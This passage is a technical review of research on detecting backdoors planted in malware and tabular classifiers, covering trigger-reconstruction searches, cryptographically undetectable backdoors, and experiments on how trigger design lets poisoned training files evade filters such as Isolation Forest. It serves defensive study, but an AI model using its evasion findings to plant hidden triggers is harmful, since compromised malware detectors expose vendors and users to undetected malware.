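Image methods can mostly ignore rounding. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) explicitly leave out finite precision and allow pixels to take any real value in the valid range. Rounding to one of 256 brightness levels moves a pixel by at most 0.2% of its range, while rounding a yes/no feature can move it by 50%.

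Relaxation can also hide a trigger that works only as a combination. Suppose features A, B and C lower the logit by 8 when all three are present and do nothing otherwise. One way to extend this to fractional values is to use the term −8 × A × B × C. With each feature at 0.1, the term contributes only −0.008, and its gradient for each feature is −0.08, a tenth of the gradient for an ordinary feature with a weight of −0.8. The optimizer will favor the ordinary feature, although adding A, B and C together would lower the logit much more. Measuring the success rate again after rounding exposes an empty trigger like the one above, but it can't recover a combination that the search never reached.

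### The smallest change that a real file can carry

Xiang's 2020 paper states the search as a constrained problem: find the smallest change that sends at least a share π of one class's images to another class. For software, the problem needs two more constraints. Using φ for the mapping from files to feature vectors and δ for the change to a vector *x*, the defender wants to

minimize c(δ), subject to

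- f(x + δ) = benign for at least a share π of the malware vectors *x*
- δ<sub>lb</sub> ≤ δ ≤ δ<sub>ub</sub>, the limits on permitted edits
- x + δ = φ(z′) for some file *z*′ that still does what the original did

Here c(δ) measures the size of the change. A realizable trigger that works on enough malware satisfies all of these constraints, so adding the last two can't exclude it. But those two constraints can exclude many natural triggers, such as deleting the SEND_SMS permission from text-message malware. In principle, this gives defenders of software classifiers an advantage over defenders of image classifiers. However, the defender has to list the permitted edits, and the search will exclude the real trigger if it uses an edit that isn't on the list.

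When an attacker can add yes/no features to an app but not remove them, a trigger is a set of features that the attacker sets to 1. It changes fewer features in an app that already has some of them than in an app that has none, so the same ten-feature trigger might lower one app's logit by 4 and another's by 2.

Some features can't change independently. The 256 byte shares in an EMBER vector add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. A flow's minimum time-to-live can't exceed its maximum. An optimizer that changes such features independently can return a vector that no program or packet stream could produce.

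**Side-effect features.** Appending 1,000 zero bytes to a 1,000-byte file that already contains 100 of them raises the share of zero bytes from 10% to 55% and halves every other byte value's share. In a million-byte file, the same edit lowers the other shares by only about 0.1%. Because the change in the feature vector differs for each file, a search for one δ that fits every sample may have no solution, even though the attacker has a single, simple trigger.

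One solution is to search over edits directly. If *e* is an edit and *z* a file, the search tests f(φ(e(z))), which automatically accounts for linked and side-effect features. This search takes more computation, because it has to apply every candidate to real files and recompute the features. It also can't use gradients, since φ generally has none.

The L1 norm is also a poor measure of the size c(δ) when features have different units. It makes sense for images and for Drebin's features, where it is the number of features added. With EMBER's features, appending 1,000 bytes to a file adds 1,000 to the norm through the file size alone, while raising the entropy of the code section from 6.37 to 7.37 adds only 1. Yet appending bytes is easy, and changing the entropy that much could mean compressing or encrypting the code. The choice of unit matters too, since recording a network flow's duration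 in seconds instead of milliseconds makes the same delay count for a thousandth as much.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units but introduces another distortion. A permission that half of all apps request has a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding it counts as a change of 2. One that appears in 1 app in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so adding it counts as a change of 100. Adding either one takes one line in the manifest. A defender could instead assign a weight to each edit, but then the smallest trigger depends on those weights.

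### A trigger spread over twenty features

Even a search that handles all of this perfectly can return the wrong answer. Suppose a malware sample has a logit of +4, and the model classifies it as benign only if the logit falls below zero. Six natural features have a weight of −0.8 each. An attacker has planted a trigger of twenty features, each with a weight of −0.3. The sample has none of these 26 features, and all of them can be added.

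| Features added | Logit |
|---|---|
| None | +4.0 |
| Five natural | 0.0 |
| Five natural and one planted | −0.3 |
| Six natural | −0.8 |
| Thirteen planted | +0.1 |
| Fourteen planted | −0.2 |
| All twenty planted | −2.0 |

The planted trigger works well, but no set of fewer than six features flips the label. Among sets of six, the natural features give the lowest logit, so the search returns them or, at best, swaps one for a planted feature. A clean model with the same six natural features would give the same result, so neither the size nor the contents of the recovered trigger reveals the backdoor. This violates Neural Cleanse's assumption about trigger size.

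Saliency is similarly unreliable on the poisoned training files. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If all 26 features are rare, each one that is present scores close to its weight. In a harmless program that contains all of them, the six natural features rank highest, at about −0.8 each. The 20 planted features rank below them, at about −0.3 each, although they contribute more in total (−6.0 against −4.8). Triggered malware is easier to examine if it has none of the natural features, because the planted ones are then the strongest evidence for "benign". But a vendor cleaning its training data may have only the harmless programs.

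If functional constraints rule out the six natural features because adding them would break the malware, the smallest permitted set consists of any fourteen of the twenty planted features. The search would still find only part of the trigger.

### Models without gradients

Many malware classifiers are tree ensembles, including the baseline model released with EMBER. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the file is larger than 50,000 bytes, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Raising the file size from 33,334 to 33,335 bytes usually doesn't change the output, because it doesn't cross any tree's threshold. The output's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow.

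Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, search using only the model's outputs. Their method looks for a trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR), but ASR is hard to optimize directly because it changes only when an input flips. They replace it with a smoothed version. For each triggered input *x*′, let *d* be the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The smoothed rate is the average over the inputs of

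1 / (1 + e<sup>−λd</sup>)

where λ controls how closely it follows the true ASR. Suppose a candidate trigger lowers the malware probability of a sample from 0.99 to 0.80. The sample is still classified as malware, so the ASR stays the same. But *d* rises from −0.98 to −0.60 and, with λ = 5, the sample's smoothed value rises from 0.007 to 0.047. The search can tell that it is making progress.

The method searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and repeatedly tries a random modification. It keeps every improvement and, early on, also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it escape local optima. It reports a backdoor if the smoothed rate of the best trigger is above 95%. Because this test doesn't compare classes, the method could in principle run on a two-class model.

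It also suits the constrained problem. Popovic's team has to specify in advance the kind of trigger, such as a patch or an image filter, and the ways of modifying it. For malware, the specification could be a list of permitted edits, and each modification would add or remove one edit. This is only a possibility, since the team tested image neural networks and not tree ensembles. Even with a smoothed success rate, many modifications would cross no threshold in any tree and so leave the rate unchanged.

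The results also show the limits of a fixed threshold. On 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, some planted patches were as large as 10 × 10, so the search had to allow patches of that size. These can turn one digit into another, and the smoothed rate approached 100% even on clean models. The AUC was 0.9, compared with 1.0 on the other datasets, and whenever the method identified the wrong target class, it chose the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits. For one attack with faint noise triggers, backdoored models averaged 75% and clean ones 16%. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.0, but someone with a single suspicious model has to rely on the threshold, and a backdoored model at the 75% average would fall below 95% and be judged clean.

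In the spread-trigger example, no limit on trigger size distinguishes the backdoored model from the clean one. A search allowed to add six or more features finds a trigger in the clean model too, while one limited to five misses the backdoor.

### Removing a class's own features

In the spread example, the six natural features hide the planted ones. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) proposes class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) to remove this kind of interference. All classes have natural features that push inputs towards them, but only the backdoor's target class also has a trigger. CSO makes the search avoid a class's natural features so that the trigger remains.

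For example, a linear model might have two internal features, the first from natural evidence and the second from the trigger. A clean class has weights (5, 0) and the target class has (3, 1). For inputs of length 1, the highest score a class can reach is the length of its weight vector, which is 5 for the clean class and √10 ≈ 3.2 for the target. A detector looking for an unusually high score would therefore pick the clean class. If it searches only directions orthogonal to the natural evidence, the highest scores become 0 and 1, and it would pick the target class.

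Neural networks need an approximation. CSO uses a few clean samples of a class to learn which internal features identify it. It then adds a penalty to an existing detector's objective that grows as the candidate trigger's internal features become more similar to those of the class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added CSO to Neural Cleanse and to MMBD, a detector that searches for the input that most strongly favours one class over the others. The table gives results on small photographs in ten classes, and each figure is based on ten models tested five times.

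| Correct results (2025) | Clean models | Small patch | Blended pattern | Warped image | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 4% |
| MMBD | 86% | 82% | 98% | 90% | 30% |
| MMBD with CSO | 96% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 76% |

These attacks used close to the minimum poison needed for the backdoor to work, which makes them hard to detect. The last column shows the case closest to malware poisoning. CSO helped MMBD a great deal there but barely helped Neural Cleanse, which, unlike MMBD, reconstructs a trigger.

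In the linear version with yes/no features, the dot product of a trigger and a sample counts the features they share. If triggers can only add features, a trigger is orthogonal to a sample only when they have no features in common. The search would therefore be limited to features that appear in none of the defender's clean benign samples. In the spread example, this could remove the six natural features and leave the planted ones. It would fail if the attacker had built the trigger from features common in ordinary software, because the rule would remove those as well.

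In a related experiment, Yang's team used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", and MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of the attacks. But the pieces were blended into other images, which could leave other traces in the network, whereas an Android permission is the same whether an attacker or an ordinary developer adds it. CSO also still relies on one class standing out from the rest, so it would need a different final test on a two-class model.

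### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find with any practical search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who trains the model and hands it over. Their more general construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and another part as space for a signature, then adds a check to the classifier that overrides the normal output if the signature is valid.

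This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography does. No efficient method that only queries the backdoored model can distinguish it from the original, which rules out a search like DeBackdoor's. A defender who reads the model's code might discover the backdoor by finding the signature check, but still couldn't feasibly construct an input that triggers it. There is also no fixed pattern to recover, because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

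A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the classification. Detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

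The stronger result doesn't carry over directly to malware classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the construction with ordinary numerical software and notes that it assumes continuous inputs that remain meaningful after a small vector is added. A list of permissions doesn't meet that condition.

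Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, allow discrete inputs and many layers, provided the first layer is random and frozen. However, their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas a malware trigger has to change the output. They also report that in Goldwasser's stronger construction, someone without the secret can efficiently find changes that work even better than the planted one. A trigger search on that construction could therefore find a change that works but isn't the planted backdoor.

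The proofs leave several defences open. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could require proof that training followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers the seller couldn't manipulate. Averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of an input can also cancel a trigger, if the defender knows a limit on the trigger's size. Most important for malware vendors, the proofs cover attackers who control the training process, not those who can only upload files to a threat feed. Goldwasser's team expects that backdoors planted through poisoned data alone are probably detectable.

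### When the attacker only poisons the data

Poisoned data has an impossibility result of its own, but of a different kind. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every possible poisoning attack on every possible kind of data. They give it the full training set and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. If there are |X| possible samples, a detector with error rate α needs a training set of roughly

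N ≥ √(β|X| × ln(1/2α))

samples or more, where β limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. With twenty yes/no features and a two-way label, there are about 2.1 million possible samples. For a 5% error rate and β = 0.5, the detector needs at least 1,550 of them. With Drebin's 545,000 features, the required number has about 82,000 digits.

A universal detector is therefore impossible for realistic malware data, but a detector doesn't have to work against every conceivable attack to be useful. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations, and conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attacker. For example, if poisoned samples could never occur in clean data, β would be zero and the limit would no longer apply.

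In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion by asking what distinguishes a trigger from other features. They added hats to some training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the resulting model tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats. The training pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, so without further assumptions there is no reason to call the hat a trigger rather than a feature of cats. The same applies to a permission that happens to be common in harmless apps.

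They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker feature.

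If each column is treated as a separate feature, the spread trigger violates this assumption, because each planted feature is weaker than each natural one. But Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks, so "contains all twenty planted features" also counts, and it could be the strongest. Their detector looks for the group of training examples that share the strongest feature, without having to identify which columns make it up. A vendor could try this approach on its poisoned files, but a buyer who has only the model could not. The approach can also require a lot of compute. To illustrate how feature strength behaves on one image dataset, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although the detector itself uses an approximation that requires less compute.

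## Experiments that vary how a malware trigger is built

An attacker chooses which features a trigger uses and what values they take. Both choices affect how easily the model learns the backdoor and how much the poisoned files stand out. Several teams have tested these effects by training the same classifier on differently built triggers.

Severi and colleagues picked their trigger features with SHAP, the attribution method a defender might use to look for a trigger. The sum of a feature's absolute SHAP values over the training set measures how heavily the model relies on that feature. Features with high sums give an attacker more influence, but a defender can use the same sums to decide which features to examine. In some of their tests, an anomaly detector caught every poisoned file when it examined only the 32 most important features, but about 1% of them when it examined every EMBER feature.

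### Rare values and familiar combinations

An attacker can choose each feature's value separately, for example by picking the one that appears least often in the training data. A model learns such a trigger easily because few other files have those values with a different label, but the combination may not occur in any other file. Few programs have 30 sections and few contain 5,000 web addresses, so a program with both stands out. In EMBER, three or four features set separately were enough to distinguish the poisoned files from all real ones.

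The alternative, Severi and colleagues' combined strategy, uses only values that already occur together in harmless files. So hundreds or thousands of files that the attacker never modified can match the trigger, even if it has 32 features.

They poisoned 6,000 files with each kind of trigger, using only the 17 features that their editing tool could change. They then tried three ways of cleaning the training data, all applied to the 32 most important features:

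- Isolation Forest divides the samples with random splits and flags those that end up alone after only a few, since unusual samples are easy to separate.
- HDBSCAN looks for tight groups, because files that share a trigger should lie close together.
- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the samples vary most and removes the 15% with the most extreme positions along it.

The table gives results for LightGBM, the type of tree ensemble released with EMBER. The percentages for harmless files are out of the 300,000 in the training set.

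| Share removed | Poison with rare values | Harmless files | Poison with combined values | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

A filter that removed files at random would remove the same proportion of poisoned and harmless files. Compared with that baseline, Isolation Forest did very well against the rare-value trigger but no better than chance against the combined trigger. HDBSCAN found most of the rare-value poison but also discarded a third of the vendor's harmless files. Spectral signatures was ineffective against both triggers on this model.

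The combined trigger hid the poison better than the rare-value trigger but made a weaker backdoor, getting 17% of malware past the LightGBM model instead of 41%. Removing part of the poison may be enough to weaken the backdoor. On a neural network trained on the same features, spectral signatures removed only 904 of the 6,000 combined-trigger files, but the retrained model caught 97% of triggered malware, up from 85%.

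When the attacker set the trigger's values separately, a clean neural network often classified nearly all of the poisoned harmless files as malware. With the combined strategy, adding the trigger changed the network's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3 percentage points. A vendor with an older model it trusts could look for new files labeled benign that the model classifies as malware with high confidence, but this would mostly expose triggers whose values were set separately.

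The same choice arises with network traffic. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) used model explanations to design triggers that work even when very little of the training data is poisoned. They also generated some triggers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how features depend on one another, to make them less conspicuous.

### The same features with different values

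The two strategies usually choose different features as well as different values, so it is hard to tell how much the values alone matter. Utomo and colleagues kept the features fixed and compared eight rules for setting their values. They trained LightGBM on EMBER 2018 and on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, poisoned 1% of the data, and ran each test three times. They also compared putting the trigger in randomly chosen harmless files with putting it in harmless files that resemble malware.

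The table covers five of the rules, with the trigger placed in malware-like files. "Found" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest flagged when set to flag 2% of samples.

| How the values were chosen | 2018: ASR | 2018: found | 2024: ASR | 2024: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest value of each feature | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
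| Low-influence values that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Combined strategy | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Typical of harmless files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

Isolation Forest again found all of the rare-value poison and almost none of the combined poison. The combined trigger was no longer weak. On the 2018 data, it got 87% of malware past the model, and the filter found none of the poisoned files. Much of this success came from the choice of files. With randomly chosen files, the combined trigger's ASR was 47% on the 2018 data and 7% on the 2024 data, where none of the eight rules exceeded 18%.

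The strategy in the third row is more worrying for defenders, because on the 2024 data it was nearly as effective as rare values, and Isolation Forest found only a tenth of the poisoned files. A backdoor can therefore be strong without making the poisoned training files conspicuous. Some of these averages are uncertain, though. For example, the combined strategy's ASR on the 2024 data had a standard deviation of 17.5 points over the three runs.

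The other two filters showed the same broad pattern. Spectral signatures found 59–98% of the poison for two of the most conspicuous rules and 1–10% for two of the stealthier ones. In the Severi experiment, the same filter did no better than chance on LightGBM, even with rare values. Utomo's team put the features on a common scale first, which may explain part of the difference. A filter that fails in one setup may still be worth trying in another.

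The team did not modify any executables, so some of these value combinations may be impossible to put into a given file. This could be true of both the stealthy and the conspicuous triggers.

### Finding poisoned files and finding the trigger

These filters search the training data for suspicious files, while a trigger search examines a finished model and returns a pattern. Good results from a filter are little evidence that a trigger search would work as well. A filter can detect poisoned files by their rare values because it can compare them with all the other files, which a trigger search can't do.

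A vendor that recovers the exact trigger may still have trouble finding the poisoned files. If the attacker used the combined strategy, searching the training set for the trigger could also return thousands of unpoisoned files that happen to match.

Neither malware team tried to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Severi's team considered Neural Cleanse but noted that it was designed for problems with many classes.

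### Triggers in nearly empty regions

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, tested both filters and a trigger search. They focused on the sparsity of malware data. For example, the number of writable sections in a program can vary widely, but almost all programs have only a few. The model trains on few examples from the rest of the range, so a handful of poisoned files there can determine its behaviour.

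The experiments used a neural network trained on EMBER. With 30 poisoned files, 0.01% of the harmless ones, a 16-feature trigger got more than 99.9% of malware past the model. In one test a single poisoned file was enough. Android features have only two possible values, so each offers much less empty space and a trigger needs more features. With ten poisoned apps, a four-feature trigger got 47% of malware past the model, and a 32-feature trigger got more than 99%.

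These triggers also worked when the team changed only features it could edit safely. The team built real files, and about 85% of 200 altered Windows programs kept their original behaviour in a test environment. All 200 altered Android apps did too.

Isolation Forest found none of the 30 poisoned Windows files and none of 100 poisoned apps, although in the earlier experiments it caught every file with rare values. Two differences may explain this. The earlier experiments had 6,000 poisoned files, and Tian and colleagues describe using the filter's default settings without first selecting the most important features. Severi and colleagues had found the filter nearly useless without that step.

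MNTD, the classifier trained to recognize backdoored models, had an AUC of 0.84 on Windows models but only 0.53 on Android ones. It learns from example backdoors that the defender makes, so it works better when they resemble the real one. The Windows examples drew on 35 editable features, and the Android examples on more than 900. MNTD had done better in the *Jigsaw Puzzle* tests against the combined strategy, whose triggers are easier to anticipate because they use features that strongly suggest harmless software.

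Tian's team then ran Neural Cleanse's search, requiring a trigger that changed the label of 99% of samples. The search returned 37 features for the Windows model and four for the Android model. None of them was in the planted 16-feature triggers.

The two searches seem to have failed for different reasons. On Android, a natural trigger used fewer features than the planted one, as in the earlier example of a trigger spread over twenty features. On Windows, the optimizer missed the planted trigger, even though that trigger worked almost every time and used fewer features than the recovered one. The planted values were far outside the normal range, and the gradient at ordinary values probably contained little information about how the model would behave there.

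The team next tried removing the empty regions before training. For Windows, they clipped extreme values to a fixed limit and merged sparse ranges with their neighbours. For Android, they dropped every feature that appeared in fewer than 1% of training samples. Accuracy on clean files hardly changed, but the Windows attack became much harder. With 2,000 poisoned files instead of 30, the attack got 59% of malware past the model.

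The trigger search now worked better. On the Windows model it returned nine features, six of which belonged to the planted trigger. On the Android model it returned seven, five of which belonged to the trigger. The team added the recovered features to some malware samples, kept their correct labels, and continued training the models on these and clean samples.

| Triggered malware caught | Before repair | After repair |
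|---|---|---|
| Windows | 41% | 97% |
| Android | 4% | 97% |

Continuing to train on clean files without the recovered features did not remove the Windows backdoor. Recovering six of sixteen features was therefore enough to repair the model, even with three wrong ones mixed in. This is encouraging evidence that trigger searches can work on malware features, but the vendor has to prepare the data this way before training, so a buyer can't apply the method to a finished model.

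Preparing the data also helped Isolation Forest, which caught 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned Windows files. However, it discarded about 206,000 harmless files and accuracy on clean files fell to 88%, which makes it impractical.

### Triggers with no fixed bytes

Models that read raw bytes have no feature columns for an attacker to set. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of trigger for such models. The first was a fixed string of random bytes, placed where it would not affect the program. The second was a latent trigger, a set of values in the model's internal features. Many different byte strings can produce the same internal values, so two files with this trigger may not share any particular string.

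The team trained MalConv and a similar network, AvastNet, on 500,000 files and then poisoned a later update of about 64,000 files. When the poisoned files kept their correct labels, the fixed string hardly worked on MalConv, which missed at most 8.5% of triggered malware even when poison made up 30% of the data. AvastNet missed up to 39%. With the latent trigger, an attacker who had a full copy of the model got all 4,000 malware samples past MalConv using only 0.1% poison. An attacker who knew only the model's design got 32% past it with 9% poison.

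Retraining on a small clean dataset removed the fixed-string backdoors, but the team doesn't report trying this on the latent one. It tested MNTD, which did no better than guessing, and STRIP, which mixes a suspicious input with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. STRIP only partially separated triggered files from clean ones.

D'Onghia and colleagues write that a defender cannot reverse-engineer the latent trigger because they chose its internal features at random. They didn't test this claim, and the argument for it is weak. Random selection makes the features hard to guess, but an optimizer can measure how the model responds instead of guessing. A search for a fixed byte string would probably fail. FeatureRE, an image method, assumes that a small group of internal features has values that force one class, and it searches for that group. This assumption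 closely fits a latent trigger, but the method would still need adapting to a two-class model that reads bytes.

A much simpler defence would zero out everything in a file except its code. The team accepts that this would disable both of its triggers. It would also destroy useful evidence, since much malware keeps its real code compressed or encrypted in other parts of the file.

### Tables with categorical columns

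Some data mixes numbers with categories, such as a flow record that contains both a duration and a protocol. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) studied backdoors in such data. They used five tables from outside security, covering census incomes, bank marketing, credit card fraud, forest types and particle physics, and two of the tables were purely numeric. Their attack represents each category as a number, so one optimizer can adjust every column, and then converts the results back to valid categories. It adds the same change to each row's existing values, so the final values differ from row to row.

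The attacker in these experiments also changes the labels of the poisoned rows, which someone uploading files to a malware feed can't do. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the trigger worked on 88–100% of test rows across four types of model. The optimizer tended to pick values close to the most common ones in each column. Isolation Forest failed here too. It flagged 520 rows in the census table, none of them poisoned. Spectral signatures missed the poison in more than three-quarters of cases, though they found most of it in the bank-marketing table.

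Tajalli and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse and report that it failed completely, because every anomaly index was below the threshold of 2. But four of the five tables have only two classes, so the index should be about 0.67 whatever the search finds. Of the 24 indices for these tables, 23 were between 0.66 and 0.69, for clean and backdoored models alike, and the other was 0.37. The indices therefore don't show whether the search recovered anything resembling the trigger, and the team doesn't report whether it did.

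The same problem seems to affect their test of Beatrix, a detector that compares correlations among a model's internal features and also uses the MAD to measure outliers. Beatrix reports the logarithm of its score, and 11 of the 12 results for backdoored two-class models were about −0.394, the natural logarithm of 0.6745 (1/1.4826).

The forest table has seven classes, which makes it a fair test of Neural Cleanse. The method missed all three backdoored models, whose anomaly indices were 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52. The highest index, 1.91, came from a clean model.

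## Experiments that reconstruct planted triggers in malware classifiers

A trigger search can only expose a backdoor if it gives different results for clean and backdoored models. Yang and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *Jigsaw Puzzle*, running an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on Android malware classifiers. The recovered triggers were about the same size in both kinds of model. But they had designed the backdoor to be hard to detect, so the failure to distinguish the models could be due to the backdoor, the data or both.

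### A backdoor for one malware family

An ordinary backdoor in a malware classifier lets any malware carrying the trigger evade detection. Yang and colleagues point out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, plants a selective backdoor that should work only for one family of related malware. The trigger works in combination with features that samples in the family tend to share, so the classifier should still label other malware as malicious even with the trigger added.

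The dataset came from AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, and contained 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malware samples from 400 families, all from 2015 and 2016. The team trained a neural network with one hidden layer on 10,000 of Drebin's yes/no features. They then used an optimizer to search for a small set of features that, when added, would make one chosen malware family look benign without doing the same for other malware. To plant the backdoor, they added these features to about 100 benign apps, 0.1% of the training set, and kept the apps' correct labels.

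The team used three families to test defences:

| Family protected | Samples | Features in the trigger | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 98% | 23% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 93% | 9% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95% | 50% |

The backdoor was only partly selective, especially for Tencentprotect, whose common features are also common in other malware. It did not reduce performance on clean apps.

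### Adapting Neural Cleanse to yes/no features

The original Neural Cleanse searches for a mask and a pattern of colours. After consulting its authors, Yang and colleagues dropped the pattern and used

A(x, m) = (1 − m)·x + m

A mask value of 1 changes x from 0 to 1 for a feature that an app lacks. A feature that the app already has stays at 1 whatever the mask value, so the search can add features but never remove them.

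The optimizer still works with fractional mask values, so the team rounded those above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, from 0.1 to 0.001.

The usual outlier test can't work here because it gives every two-class model the same index. The experiment instead compared trigger sizes between backdoored and clean models. A defender with a single suspicious model couldn't do this without training clean models for comparison. But the comparison is more informative as an experiment than the outlier test, because it shows whether trigger size indicates a backdoor at all.

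### A clean model already has a trigger

The table gives the number of features in each recovered trigger. All of the triggers had success rates above 99%.

| Target class and model | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benign", clean model | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| "Benign", backdoored model | 28 | 20 | 22 |
| "Malware", clean model | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| "Malware", backdoored model | 6 | 7 | 8 |

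The backdoor's target class is "benign", so the backdoored models should have had much smaller triggers than the clean ones in that half of the table. One trigger was smaller by a single feature, and the other two were larger. Yang and colleagues report one number per case and don't report how much it varies between runs. The increase from 21 to 28 may be noise, but noise that large could also hide a real decrease of several features.

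The 21-feature triggers in the clean models are the most damaging result. Neural Cleanse assumes that only a planted shortcut lets a small change force nearly every input into one class. Here a clean model has such a shortcut too. Its 21 features are few compared with the 10,000 available, or with the 50 or so that a typical malware sample already contains. Yang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of features can get malware past a clean model. These would be natural triggers, and the planted ones, with 18 to 23 features, were about the same size. Even a perfect search would have found little difference between them. (The search may also have missed natural triggers with fewer than 21 features.)

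Comparing trigger sizes between the two classes within one model would be misleading. Making benign apps look malicious took only 6 to 8 features, about a third as many as making malware look benign. A defender who suspected the class with the smaller trigger would pick "malware" every time, whether or not the model was backdoored. An app may need fewer suspicious features to be classified as malware than benign features to be classified as benign.

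*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a similar problem in image models, where Neural Cleanse finds highly successful triggers for unpoisoned classes, and proposes adding a calibration step. For malware, calibration would mean training clean models to establish that 21-feature triggers are normal. That would prevent false alarms about those triggers, but it wouldn't help distinguish a planted trigger of the same size.

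### The planted trigger was not a valid answer

The backdoor's selectivity also makes its trigger hard to reconstruct. Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger works on inputs from any source class, as Guo and colleagues note in their survey. In a malware classifier, the only source class that matters is malware, and Jigsaw Puzzle's triggers work on only part of it. Combining the success rates in the first table gives rough rates for malware as a whole of 24% for the Mobisec trigger, 10% for Leadbolt and 50% for Tencentprotect. The search required a trigger to work more than 99% of the time, so none of the planted triggers would have qualified, whatever their size.

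Testing an ordinary backdoor would help separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues made one for their other tests, using as its trigger the 10 to 20 features that a linear model most strongly associated with benign apps. It worked on 99.98% of malware, but neither the 2022 preprint nor the version published in 2023 reports running Neural Cleanse on it. A universal trigger of ten features, less than half the size of the natural one, might have stood out, but one with 20 features probably would not have.

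The team also ran Severi and colleagues' explanation-guided attack on the same Android data. It needed an 80-feature trigger and 4% poisoned data to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. That trigger is almost four times the size of the natural one, so a search for the smallest trigger would be unlikely to return it, or even a large part of it.

The appendix reports how many features each recovered trigger had, but not whether any of those features belonged to the planted trigger. The sizes show that this version of Neural Cleanse could not flag the backdoored models, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could recover part of the trigger. A recovered trigger of normal size could still contain some of the planted features, which might be enough to repair the model.

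### Restricting the search to possible edits

The search could add any of the 10,000 features, but the attacker could use only 2,171. Yang and colleagues put triggers into real apps by transplanting code from benign apps, and they found suitable code for only that many features. Limiting the search to those features would exclude some natural triggers but no planted ones. A defender wouldn't know the exact list, since it depends on the attacker's tools and the apps that supplied the code. The team gave the list to another detector, MNTD, but doesn't report giving it to Neural Cleanse.

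On Android, the explanation-guided attack chooses from a much shorter list, changing only the 309 hardware and permission features. It needs an 80-feature trigger, which suggests that each of these features has little influence, so natural triggers made only from them may be much larger than 21 features. A search limited to these features might therefore do better, but this is untested.

Transplanted code also brings in side-effect features. In one example, Yang and colleagues needed seven features for a Mobisec trigger, and the code that supplied them added 24 more. The poisoned apps would contain all 31, but a search for the smallest trigger would tend to leave out features that don't help change the label. Knowing the side-effect features would help a vendor looking for poisoned files, because a longer pattern matches fewer innocent apps.

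### Searching one family at a time

A selective trigger can meet the search's criteria if the search uses only malware from the family the trigger protects. When inserted into real apps, the Leadbolt trigger had only six features and worked on 79% of Leadbolt samples but 4% of other malware. A search over all malware would reject this trigger, but a search over Leadbolt alone might find it if the required success rate were slightly lower.

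Yang and colleagues suggest scanning every family separately, but leave this to future work. With 400 families, separate scans would also give Neural Cleanse's outlier test 400 trigger sizes to compare instead of two.

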